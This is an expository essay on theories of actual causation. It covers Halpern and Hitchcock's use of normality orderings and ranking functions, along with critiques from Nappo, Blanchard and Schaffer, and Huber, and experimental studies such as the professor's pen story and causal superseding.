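A person can draw or refuse each of the four inferences associated with "if A, then B", which makes sixteen patterns. Suppose she infers only B from A and ¬B from ¬A. Then A ∧ B must rank below A ∧ ¬B, which ranks no higher than ¬A ∧ ¬B, which ranks below ¬A ∧ B, which ranks no higher than A ∧ B. A ∧ B would therefore have to rank below itself, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises if she infers only ¬A from ¬B and A from B. Each of the other fourteen patterns fits some ranking function. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people use ranks, though a fitted ranking can indicate what a person takes for granted. Eichhorn, Kern-Isberner and Ragni (2018) proposed a model based on ranking functions that allows for such background knowledge.

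Ranking functions also need added background knowledge to explain a well-known result by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. People who learn that Lisa will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one, readily conclude that she will be in the library. Many withdraw the conclusion when they also read "if the library is open, then Lisa will study late in the library". According to Kern-Isberner and colleagues, Ragni and colleagues found in 2017 that ranking functions do not produce this effect on their own. If the two conditionals are encoded as separate defaults, Lisa is still in the library in the most normal world where she has an essay. If readers instead merge them into "if Lisa has an essay and the library is open, she will study there", a world where she has an essay but the library is closed and she is not there violates no default. That world is then also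 among the most normal, with rank 0, so the conclusion no longer follows.

Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues tested a different part of the theory in 2016, Spohn's proposal that "if A, then B" can express that A is a reason for B. On another view, a person accepts the conditional when she believes B on the supposition that A is true, which makes "if Ann wears red, the sun will rise tomorrow" acceptable. Participants rated how probable and how acceptable various conditionals were, and their ratings supported Spohn's proposal, although a 2019 study found that individuals differ. This evidence for ranks is indirect, because a reason can be defined in the same way using probabilities.

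One finding gives some indirect support to the idea that ranks might suit the mind better than probabilities do. People often neglect how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test. In 2011, Juslin and colleagues reduced this error by presenting the numbers as logarithms, which people can add instead of multiplying. Ranks also combine by addition, but the experiment did not use them.

### Could anyone store such an ordering?

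Halpern and Hitchcock want their model to describe how people actually think, so they have to answer the objection that nobody could store a normality ordering. The doctor with five yes/no questions about a headache has 32 worlds to order. There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> strict orders of these worlds, and storing one of them takes about 118 bits, or yes/no answers. She also has to store the causal equations, which give the value of each variable for every combination of values of the others, and with five variables these take another 80 bits. Nearly two hundred bits is a lot to memorise but not absurd. With 50 variables, however, there are 2<sup>50</sup> worlds, and Halpern and Hitchcock estimate that the model takes roughly 50 × 2<sup>50</sup> bits, or about seven million gigabytes.

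The first step is to shorten the equations. As in a Bayesian network, tables with 400 entries in total are enough for fifty yes/no variables if none depends directly on more than three others. When a variable depends on many others, a short formula can sometimes replace its table. An election with eleven voters and two candidates has 2,048 possible combinations of votes, but the rule that six votes win covers them all.

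Normality can be treated in the same way. For each variable, the doctor keeps a small table of how plausible its values are, given the variables it depends on directly. She might record that a headache is plausible after a head injury and implausible without any of its usual causes. She can work out how any two worlds compare from these entries, just as typical values ordered the forest worlds, so she doesn't store an order of worlds. A partial ordering saves space, because she can leave out comparisons she has no view about.

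The final step uses the equations a second time. Variables typically take the values their equations specify, so the doctor can read most of the plausibility tables off the equations. She writes down only the exceptions and the typical values of variables whose causes lie outside the model. For the forest, she needs only the equation for the fire and the information that lightning and dropped matches are atypical. If she wants to treat arson as more atypical than lightning, she has to state that and also state that the absence of arson is more typical than the absence of lightning. With probabilities, the second claim would follow from the first.

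In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of an exception, a university department's chair forbids professors to take pens from the office, but Professor Smith takes one anyway. The equation for his behaviour must have him taking a pen whether or not the policy exists, yet if the policy exists, taking one is atypical. His plausibility table therefore cannot be derived from the equation. Huber has proposed storing only a ranking function and deriving the equations from it. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that this would not clearly take less space, and that a single ordering could not represent both what Smith will do and what the policy forbids.

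The space the method saves depends on the number of exceptions, which Halpern and Hitchcock only hope is small. Each rule that people regularly break may add an exception. But even several hundred exceptions would be negligible compared with 2<sup>50</sup> worlds, so the storage objection fails when most variables depend on only a few others.

Even if a model is small enough to remember, people may not use it, and Halpern and Hitchcock report no experiment on whether they do. Small tables also don't explain how a person would search 2<sup>50</sup> worlds for the most normal ones that fit what she has just learned. The errors in the experiments have little to do with storage. Kuhnmünch and Ragni's factory problems typically involved three properties, which need only eight worlds, and nearly half the students still chained their defaults.

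## How does normality enter a definition of cause?

Halpern and Hitchcock's doctor stores causal equations alongside her normality ordering because she wants to know what caused a headache as well as what to expect. Philosophers call the first a question of actual causation, which concerns particular events ("the match caused the fire") rather than general tendencies ("smoking causes cancer"). Halpern and Hitchcock started from an existing definition of actual cause that uses only equations, and used normality to repair it in cases where it conflicts with what most people think.

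### Equations for a forest fire

A causal model consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The forest model has three variables: lightning, a match that an arsonist may drop, and fire. If the wood is dry, the equation for fire gives a fire when there is lightning or a dropped match. If the wood is too wet for one source to ignite it, the equation requires both.

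The equations work in one direction. Lightning in the dry forest produces a fire, but a fire started in some other way does not make lightning strike. To work out what would have happened if someone had stopped the arsonist, a theorist sets the match to "not dropped", leaves the equation for the fire unchanged and recalculates. This is called an intervention. If lightning has struck, the fire still occurs in the dry forest but not in the wet one.

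A model's exogenous variables represent things that are taken as given, such as the humidity or the arsonist's state of mind. A context is a full setting of these variables. The equations determine the other variables, which are endogenous. If no variable affects itself through a loop, each context fixes the value of every endogenous variable. The worlds that Halpern and Hitchcock order assign values only to the endogenous variables, as in the list of eight forest worlds.

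Halpern and Hitchcock argue that using causal equations to define causes is not circular, because the equations record only what would happen under various interventions. Someone can know that either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire without knowing what caused a particular fire.

### When either cause was enough

The simplest definition is the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume suggested the idea in 1748, and courts use the test widely. It works in the wet forest, where the fire needed both the match and the lightning. It fails in the dry forest when both are present, because either one alone would have burned the forest, so neither counts as a cause.

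The test also fails when one potential cause preempts another. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example from Hitchcock's (2007) *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*. An assassin poisons a drink, and a backup stands ready to poison it if he doesn't. The victim drinks it and dies. The assassin clearly caused the death, but the victim would have died without him because the backup would have poisoned the drink.

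In 2005 Halpern and Pearl published a definition that handles both problems by running the but-for test under altered circumstances. Event A is an actual cause of event B if four conditions hold:

1. A and B both happened.
2. One can hold some of the other variables fixed, at their actual values or at different ones, so that B would not have happened without A.
3. With A in place, B still happens when one holds those variables fixed, or only some of them, and even if one also returns any of the remaining variables to its actual value.
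4. A contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused the fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a further cause.

In the dry forest, the theorist holds the match fixed at "not dropped". A fire then occurs with lightning but not without it, so the lightning is a cause. The same reasoning makes the dropped match a cause. The witness is the world that meets condition 2, where neither the candidate cause nor the outcome occurs. For the lightning, this is the world with no lightning, no dropped match and no fire.

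Condition 3 distinguishes the assassin, who caused the death, from his backup, whose readiness did not. To show that the assassin was a cause, the theorist holds fixed the fact that the backup added no poison. The victim then dies if the assassin acts and lives if he doesn't. To show that the backup's readiness was a cause, the theorist has to suppose that the assassin does nothing. The victim then dies if the backup is ready and lives if she is not, so condition 2 holds. But condition 3 fails, because it allows the theorist to restore the fact that the backup added no poison, and then the victim lives even though the backup was ready.

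### An antidote nobody needed

The definition conflicts with ordinary judgment in a different poisoning case. An assassin who planned to poison a victim's coffee decides not to. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, but this case has the same equations as the dry forest case.

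| | Dry forest | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | lightning strikes | the assassin adds no poison |
| Second factor | someone drops a match | the bodyguard adds an antidote |
| Outcome | the forest burns | the victim survives |
| Equation | either factor is enough | either factor is enough |
| Causes under the 2005 definition | both | both |
| What most people say | both | the antidote is not a cause |

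To show that the antidote is a cause, the theorist supposes that the assassin did add the poison. The victim then survives with the antidote and dies without it, just as the fire depends on the match once one supposes that there was no lightning. The two situations have the same structure, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the problem of isomorphism, so any definition that uses only the equations has to give the same answer for the antidote as for the match.

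### Which witnesses count

Kahneman and Miller observed that people mentally undo exceptional events more readily than routine ones. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, turned this observation into an extra requirement in the definition of cause. He gave each world a rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds, and required the witness to have a rank no higher than that of the actual world. In the forest example, lightning and dropped matches are both unusual. The witness removes both, so it is more normal than the actual world, and both remain causes.

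Halpern first considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than what actually happened, but he dropped this requirement because it gives the wrong result for some elections. Suppose a candidate wins six votes to five. Each of the six voters should count as a cause of the victory, because the result would have been different if any one of them had switched. But if all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness is strictly more normal than the actual vote, so the victory would have no cause.

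In the coffee example, Halpern suggests rank 0 for worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 for worlds with one of the two, and rank 2 for worlds with both. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause, but that doesn't follow from these ranks. The last column of the table gives ranks that do support his conclusion.

| Poison | Antidote | Victim | | Halpern's ranks | Ranks if poison is worse |
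|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | lives | | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | lives | the actual world | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | dies | the witness | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | lives | | 2 | 3 |

With Halpern's ranks, the witness is as normal as the actual world. His rule allows ties, so the antidote remains a cause. To exclude it, the theorist has to rank poison as more abnormal than an antidote, as in the last column.

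Halpern and Hitchcock replace the ranks with a partial preorder and require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. They assume that adding poison and adding an antidote are both atypical. The actual world is atypical because of the antidote, and the witness is atypical because of the poison. Neither set of departures from what is typical contains the other, so the two worlds are incomparable. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

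So incomparability gives the expected answer without a judgment about whether poison is more abnormal than an antidote. A ranked ordering requires such a judgment, and only one of the three possible judgments gives that result. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the required judgment is not very natural. That point is less convincing, since poisoning people is both rarer and worse than giving them a harmless substance, and Halpern and Hitchcock themselves count poisoning as atypical because it is wrong and unusual. Incomparability seems more useful when nobody could say which departure is greater.

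An antidote that works still counts as a cause under this rule. If the assassin had added the poison, the actual world would contain both poison and antidote, and the witness only the poison. The witness would then be more normal, so the antidote would be a cause of the survival. The rule also implies that the assassin's restraint is not a cause in the original story, because it has the same witness as the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive. The alternative would be to count everyone who might have poisoned a coffee drinker and didn't as a cause of her survival.

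Whether something is normal can depend on other facts. In another of Halpern's examples, Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 is assigned to him on Monday and forgets to treat him, and Billy is still ill on Tuesday. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so the 2005 definition makes all 100 omissions causes. Halpern ranks the worlds like this:

| World | Number of worlds | Rank |
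|---|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned and none treats Billy | 1 | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 100 | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 100 | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 9,900 | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. If doctor 1 had treated Billy, the rank would have been 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. If doctor 7 had treated Billy while doctor 1 was assigned to him, the rank would have been 3, so doctor 7's omission is not a cause.

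Halpern's 2008 wording requires only that *some* world of low enough rank contain the imagined change. Taken literally, it still makes doctor 7's omission a cause, because doctor 7 treats Billy in the world where doctor 7 is the assigned doctor, and that world has rank 1. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this by comparing the actual world with the particular world that results from the change, in which Billy is still doctor 1's patient.

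Halpern's *Actual Causality* presents a later version, as an alternative approach, that orders contexts instead of worlds. The dry forest has eight worlds but only four contexts, one for each combination of lightning and match, because the equation determines whether there is a fire. A theorist who orders contexts therefore doesn't need to grade worlds that break the equations.

### Better and worse causes

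People asked for the cause of an event usually name one, even when the definition allows several. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people name the best cause and that normality determines which is best. A candidate may have several witnesses, so Halpern and Hitchcock compare the most normal witness for each candidate, and the candidate whose witness is more normal is the better cause.

Suppose a fire needed both a lit match and oxygen. People take oxygen for granted, so a world without it is very abnormal. The witness for the match, where there is oxygen but no lit match, is at least as normal as the actual world. The witness for the oxygen, where there is a lit match but no oxygen, is less normal than the actual world. A cause must have a witness at least as normal as the actual world, so the match is a cause and the oxygen is not.

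If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen is atypical too. The witness for the oxygen is then about as normal as the witness for the match, and people would be willing to call the oxygen a cause. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might still seem the main cause because it changes, while the oxygen is simply there. They reply that a theorist could treat the chamber's initial state as the default, which restores the original ordering.

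*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2018) describes an earlier method, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, that grades causes without using normality. It counts how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended directly on the candidate cause. If the number is *N*, the candidate's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). In a 6–5 victory, each voter for the winner has degree 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has degree 1/6. This method distinguishes the dry forest, where the lightning has degree 1/2, from the wet one, where it has degree 1. But the match and the oxygen both have degree 1, so of the two methods, only grading by normality can explain why people name the match.

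Normality also offers a way to describe disagreements. While a homeowner is on holiday, the weather is hot, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Cool weather would have saved them, and so would watering. Philosophers agree about this but disagree about whether the neighbour's omission caused the flowers to die. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions by how each orders three worlds:

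- **Actual**: it is hot, nobody waters the flowers, and they die.
- **Cool**: it is cool, nobody waters the flowers, and they live. This is the witness for the heat.
- **Watered**: it is hot, the neighbour waters the flowers, and they live. This is the witness for the omission.

| Position | Defenders | Ordering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Beebee, Moore | Cool ≻ Actual ≻ Watered | Only the heat is a cause. |
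| Omissions are genuine causes | Lewis, Schaffer | Cool ≡ Watered ≽ Actual, or nearly so | Both are causes, and about equally good ones. |
| Omissions have a secondary status | Dowe, Hall | Cool ≻ Watered ≽ Actual | Both are causes, but the heat is a better one. |
| It depends on whether the person was supposed to act | McGrath | Watered ≽ Actual only if the neighbour was supposed to water | The omission is a cause only if there was such an obligation or expectation. |

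Most of these orderings follow from judgments about which values are typical. If hot weather and watering are both atypical, the watered world has two departures from typical values and the actual world has one, which gives the first position. If watering and not watering are equally typical, those two worlds tie, which gives the third. If the neighbour has promised to water the flowers, not watering is a departure, so the actual world has two departures and each witness has a different one of them. The heat and the omission are then both causes, and neither is better than the other.

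The second and third positions are harder to tell apart. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the second as having a smaller gap between the two witnesses, but representing a smaller gap would require a ranking function, because a partial preorder can only make the witnesses tie.

Two of the positions have awkward consequences. Someone who denies that omissions are causes has to decide what an omission is. If a film hero survives a gas attack by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she did something or merely didn't breathe. Someone who accepts all omissions as causes has to count the other neighbours' failures to water the flowers as causes too.

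Livengood asked what McGrath's view implies if the homeowner had asked a neighbour whom everyone knows to be unreliable. This neighbour ought to water the flowers, but nobody expects it. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame this neighbour morally just as much as a reliable one, but would call the omission less of a cause and assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing badly.

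### Does normality decide what would have happened?

Halpern and Hitchcock use normality only to choose among witnesses. The equations alone determine whether the forest would have burned without the match. David Lewis's standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, evaluates "what if" statements by how similar other possible worlds are to the actual one. Huber and the philosopher Peter Menzies give normality a larger role than Halpern and Hitchcock do, letting it help determine which worlds are relevant.

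*Structural Equations and Beyond* (Huber, 2013) starts from the point that recent theories of cause rely on two separate elements, equations for the causal laws and ranks for normality. Huber states two constraints under which a single "counterfactual model" can represent both. This underlies his proposal to store only a ranking function and derive the equations from it.

Whether a counterfactual is true has to depend on what actually happened as well as on what is normal. Suppose that "if A had been so, B would have been so" were true whenever B holds in the most normal A-worlds. In a dry forest, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to start a fire. The most normal world without the match has no lightning either, so it would be true that there would have been no fire without the match. The same reasoning applies to the lightning, so both would pass the but-for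 test. But this would be a bad guide to action, since a ranger who had stopped the arsonist that night would still have seen the forest burn.

Halpern and Hitchcock avoid the difficulty by giving the equations and the ordering separate roles. The equations represent patterns that someone could test by intervening, and the ordering represents norms and other context-dependent factors. Huber's approach is simpler, and it would explain why expectations and laws seem to fit together so well. But it requires his constraints to hold, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock can combine any ordering with any set of equations.

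### Can a theorist get any verdict she likes?

Critics most often object to that freedom. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that in many cases people have no view about what is normal until they know which event they want to call the cause. He imagines an automatic switch that sends a train through the mountains or along the sea with equal probability. Today the sea line is blocked, the switch points to the mountains, and the train arrives. He thinks the position of the switch caused the arrival. But neither position is more usual or more proper than the other, and if one ranks worlds by whether the train arrives, the witness is less normal than the actual world and the switch is not a cause. The theorist can rank the two worlds as equally normal, but Nappo sees no reason to do so except that it gives the right answer.

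Halpern and Hitchcock's method does supply a reason, because the method counts a variable as typical when it follows its equation. The train arrives if the switch points to the mountains and doesn't if it points to the sea, so both worlds are typical in this respect. The two positions of the switch are also equally typical, so the worlds are equally normal and the switch is a cause. The theorist must not add that trains typically arrive, but that restriction is a general policy rather than an adjustment for this case.

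Nappo's second example is harder to answer. This time the mountain line is blocked, the switch points to the mountains, and engineers activate a safety system that clears the line just in time. They do this every day because they distrust the reports they get. Activating the system is therefore typical, and the witness, a world where they don't activate it, is less normal than the actual world. So the activation is not a cause under the amended definition, even though it saved the train. The same would be true if a bodyguard put an antidote in the coffee every morning and one morning it saved the victim from poison.

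Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a dam survives abnormally heavy rain and spares a town. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding would not count as a cause. They reply that what is typical of a dam can depend on the weather, and that a dam's breaking in such rain would not be atypical. Their reply works for the dam, but the engineers' routine covers exactly the days when the line is blocked, so not activating the system would be atypical on those days too. A defender could treat off as the system's default state, since the system is off until someone acts. Nappo accepts that some such standard is always available and regards this as the problem.

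A theorist could instead drop the requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world and keep only the grading. The daily antidote would then be a weak cause, because its witness is abnormal. But the antidote that nobody needed would also become a weak cause, unless something else excluded it.

Nappo also argues that if causal judgments depended on normality, they would shift when people attended to different norms, and he finds no such shift in his own judgments about the engineers. Intuitions about a few cases cannot settle this. Experimenters can vary the norms and ask people for their judgments, and if they measure normality separately, theorists can no longer choose a normality ordering to fit the causal judgment. Halpern and Hitchcock leave that work to others, and until someone does it, the framework is better at describing disagreement about the flowers than at predicting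 it.

### Is causation then a matter of opinion?

People differ about what is right or usual, so a definition that uses normality seems to make causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock list the related worries that causation would become socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that actual causation has all these features, but reply that the equations are objective. Once a theorist has chosen suitable variables, there is a correct answer about how they depend on one another, whatever anyone values. Actual causation is a more specialised notion, which people use after the event to assign responsibility.

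The opposing tradition goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it. Lewis wrote of the habit of picking out one of these conditions, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." On his view, each event in the set is objectively a cause, and practical interests affect only which one people mention. Halpern and Hitchcock agree with Lewis that the dependence between events is objective and that people select among causes according to their interests. They disagree with him about whether that selection is part of the concept of actual cause or something people do afterwards.

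*Cause without Default* (Blanchard and Schaffer 2017) treats the influence of normality as a bias, comparable to errors in judging probability, which nobody would build into the probability calculus. The comparison would be stronger if there were a similar way to show that the person is mistaken. Someone who misjudges probabilities can lose money by betting on them, but it is hard to say what someone gets wrong by blaming a fire on the match and not the oxygen. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that selecting causes this way is useful because it identifies good targets for intervention, such as matches for a forester who wants fewer fires.

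A philosopher who wants to keep values out of causation can still use the framework. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest taking the state of a system at some starting time as its default, or the way the system would develop if nothing disturbed it. A body's continued uniform motion then needs no cause; only a change in its motion does. This makes the ordering more objective, though someone still has to choose the starting time and decide what counts as a disturbance.

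### Would better variables do the work?

Blanchard and Schaffer also argue that the definition doesn't need normality because the problem cases come from poor models. For the coffee, they add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, so the victim survives if there is no poison or if neutralisation occurs. The antidote now fails condition 3. Survival depends on the antidote only if we suppose there was poison, and the condition then lets us restore the fact that no neutralisation took place. The victim then dies even with the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this solution in a footnote and call it "arguably preferable" to their own.

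One of Nappo's examples unintentionally strengthens their case. Suzy throws a ball to Billy, who is behind a transparent partition, and Billy's dog leaps up and catches the ball before it reaches the partition. Either the dog or the partition was enough to keep the ball from Billy, so a three-variable model has the same equation as the dry forest example. The leap and the partition are both unusual, and the witness without them is more normal than what happened. The partition is therefore a cause under the amended definition, even though the ball never touched it.

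Nappo reports that adding variables for whether the ball hits the partition and whether it ends up in the dog's mouth makes no difference, but under condition 3 it does. If the dog doesn't catch the ball and we restore the fact that the ball never hits the partition, Billy receives the ball even with the partition up. The partition therefore fails the test for the same reason that the backup assassin's readiness did. Better variables thus solve a case that normality does not.

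A story in which two bodyguards fake a rescue shows the reverse. The first puts an antidote in the drink, and the second adds poison only after he knows the antidote is there. The victim survives, and most people, though not all, deny that the antidote saved him, because without it there would have been no poison. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is still a cause, because if the poison is held fixed, the victim lives with the antidote and dies without it. Adding a variable for neutralisation does not change this, because the antidote really did neutralise the poison.

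Halpern and Hitchcock can exclude the antidote as a cause if they compare the ways in which the second bodyguard might behave, as well as the values that variables take. Values alone are not enough, because the witness contains poison but no antidote. It has one atypical value and the actual world has two, so the antidote would still be a cause. For the bodyguard's behavior, it is most typical that he never adds poison, less typical that he adds it only after the antidote, and least typical that he adds it regardless, which would make him a murderer instead of a fraud. The witness requires this last behavior. It is more normal than the actual world in its values but less normal in the bodyguard's behavior, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause. This answer is plausible, but an opponent could say that Halpern and Hitchcock refined the ordering because the simpler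 one gave the wrong result.

They could also express the difference with a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that adding such variables can always make every variable typically follow its equation, but they warn that the added variables may not correspond to anything real. The model would still need normality, because murderous intentions have to be less typical than deceitful ones.

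The choice of variables also depends on normality. Nappo uses an example from Menzies in which neither the gardener nor the Queen waters the plants, and they die. The easiest way to avoid calling the Queen's omission a cause is to leave her out of the model, but she is left out because nobody expects her to water plants. Similarly, Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a theorist can treat oxygen as a background condition, which prevents it from being a cause without the need for a normality ordering. Nappo concludes that choosing variables and solving the problem of isomorphism are the same problem, and he thinks neither proposal explains why people select causes as they do.

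The same difficulty affects the argument from the dead flowers, which holds that if two philosophers share a causal model and still disagree, something besides the equations must explain their disagreement. Fischer points out in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that if the argument describes how people actually reason, one can reply, much as Blanchard and Schaffer do, that the model should be adjusted. The philosopher who denies that the neighbour caused anything may be using a model that leaves the neighbour out.

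McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that even whether a model is accurate depends on which possibilities one takes into account. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* objects to theories whose verdicts change when someone adds an inessential variable, and develops one whose verdicts stay the same when such variables are removed. One still has to decide what is normal, even with a theory that is stable in this way. In Gallow's (2023) *How to trace a causal process*, one finds the effects of a cause by following its consequences step by step, but the rules for doing so depend on a prior distinction between default states and departures from them.

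## Do people pick out abnormal events as causes?

Many experiments have found that people's causal judgments shift when they attend to different norms, although Nappo's own did not. The best-known experiment uses a story about pens.

### The professor's pen

A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups usually take them, although the receptionist keeps emailing reminders of the rule. One Monday morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

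Knobe and Fraser used this story in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). Mean agreement was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". The receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had left one, so both are causes under the but-for test.

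Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They also tried a version in which professors are allowed to take pens too. The table adds 4 to Knobe and Fraser's figures to put them on the same scale.

| Version | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, only assistants may take pens | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 2010, only assistants may take pens | 4.05 | 2.51 |
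| 2010, both may take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The replication also found a gap between the two people's ratings, but it was less than half as large as the original one. On average, its participants were almost exactly neutral about whether the professor caused the problem (4.05). When both people may take pens, the professor's rating falls by about a point and the assistant's rises by about a point, although the assistant does the same permitted thing in both versions.

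Halpern and Hitchcock explain the gap by comparing witnesses. The witness for the professor's act is a world where only the assistant takes a pen, and the witness for the assistant's act is a world where only the professor does. Their method counts departures from typical values. Assuming that assistants typically take pens, and that professors typically do so only when the rules allow it, the first world has fewer departures and is therefore more normal, so the professor's act ranks higher as a cause.

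| World | Departures if only assistants may take pens | Departures if both may |
|---|---|---|
| Both take a pen (the actual world) | the professor takes one | none |
| Only the assistant takes one (witness for the professor) | none | the professor doesn't take one |
| Only the professor takes one (witness for the assistant) | the professor takes one, the assistant doesn't | the assistant doesn't take one |

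Under the original rule, the professor's witness is more normal than the actual world and the assistant's is less normal, so only the professor is a cause. If both may take pens, both witnesses are less normal than the actual world, so neither person is a cause. This fits the two ratings below the midpoint, but it does not explain why the assistant's rating rose, since he fails the requirement in both versions. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the rise by grading causes. They hold that people are less willing to call something a cause when another candidate is at least as good, and that the professor is a much better candidate when he is breaking a rule.

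The assumption about professors matters because they usually do take pens in the story, so a theorist who went by frequency alone would give both versions the same ordering. The ordering has to give the rule more weight than the habit. Halpern and Hitchcock add that people must be able to tell that someone broke the rule before they decide what caused the problem. This is easy with a rule about pens, but a rule such as "don't cause problems" would make the explanation circular.

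In *Norms in Actual Causation*, the philosopher Jenn McDonald proposes instead that people first correct whatever broke a norm. In this case, they imagine the professor leaving the pens alone. The problem then goes away, so he counts as a cause. To judge the assistant, they keep that correction in place and ask whether his taking a pen would still matter. It would not, because a pen would remain either way. If both may take pens, there is nothing to correct, so the assistant's act matters. This directly explains why his causal rating rose. But the same reasoning implies that both people are causes in that version, whereas participants leaned slightly towards saying that neither was.

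### Rules, rarity and malfunction

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, call the effect in the pen story abnormal inflation. When an outcome needed several events, people consider one of them more of a cause if it was abnormal. Icard and his colleagues hold that breaking a rule and being improbable both have this effect, and they treat both as contributing to a single judgment of normality.

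The philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that improbability might be enough for people to pick out an event as a cause. Breaking company policy is unusual, so people who seem to react to a broken rule may be reacting to a rare event. Knobe and Fraser made taking pens usual for both professors and assistants to exclude this explanation. In 2009, Roxborough and Cumby set rarity against the rule with a version in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, and professors are not allowed to but always do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

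Roxborough and Cumby nevertheless concluded that rarity matters too, but their evidence is weak. They had predicted that the assistant would get a higher rating when his act was rare, and he did not. It was the professor's rating that differed from Knobe and Fraser's result, and Roxborough and Cumby made that comparison only afterwards. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, object that the comparison was between two separate studies of undergraduates in different countries, one with only 18 participants.

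Sytsma and colleagues also distinguished acts that are rare in a group from acts that are rare for the person who does them. If a tenth of the professors at a university smoke during every break and the rest never do, smoking during a break is unusual for a professor there but usual for the smokers. In their first study, 151 people read versions of the pen story in which taking pens was usual or unusual among assistants or professors. This made no significant difference to their causal ratings, or to those of 183 other people who were told nothing about who was allowed to take pens.

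Individual habits did affect ratings, but in the opposite direction from abnormal inflation. People rated someone as more of a cause if he took pens nearly every time he passed the desk. This effect could outweigh the rule, since an assistant who habitually took pens with permission was rated higher than a professor who broke the rule by taking one but didn't usually take pens. Participants might have assumed that the habitual taker had taken several pens that day, so Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove the delay before the problem arose. The effect remained, and it appeared again in a final study of 760 people that varied both group and individual habits.

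*Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2018) found that people sometimes treat a rare act as more of a cause than a frequent one. Its animated clips show a market place with two central parking spaces. Tom parks there every day from Monday to Friday and Ben only on Friday, when a delivery truck that needs one space finds both full. When a sign told the drivers that a truck might come on Fridays, people rated Ben's part in the failed delivery at 6.07 on a scale from 0 to 10 and Tom's at 4.86. Without the sign, there was no reliable difference between the two ratings. In a second experiment with 735 people, the truck could come on any day with some probability, and how often each man parked no longer affected the ratings.

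The conflict may arise because a habit of taking pens makes a shortage more likely, while Tom's parking earlier in the week harms nobody. Whatever the reason, it is not safe to assume that people's actions generally seem more causal when they are rare.

Broken norms have a steadier effect, and the norm need not be moral. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) describe a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. By design, only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. When both touch it, people are more inclined to say that the red wire caused the short circuit.

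The norm may also come from participants' own moral views. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used stories about abortion and euthanasia, on which people disagree morally. According to Icard and colleagues, participants with opposing moral views gave correspondingly opposing answers about whether the person who performed the act had caused the outcome. This makes it less likely that the pen result came from an accident of wording, because here everyone could read the same words. But researchers can't assign moral views at random, and people who disagree about abortion differ in many other ways that might affect their answers.

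### When something else was abnormal

The rise in the assistant's rating is an example of supersession, the tendency to call an event less of a cause when another needed event was abnormal. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reports the effect in a case where nobody does anything wrong. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. In one version he wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2, and in the other he needs heads and a total of more than 11. In both versions he gets heads and a 12, so he wins. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when he needed more than 11.

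The chance of beating 2 with two dice is 35 in 36, and the chance of beating 11 is 1 in 36. The witness for the coin flip is a turn on which the coin lands tails and the dice still beat the target. That turn is ordinary if the target is easy and extraordinary if it is hard, so an ordering of worlds makes the coin a weaker cause in the hard game. This works only if the ordering ranks worlds by whether the dice beat the target rather than by the number they showed, because Alex rolls a 12 in both versions, which is equally improbable in both.

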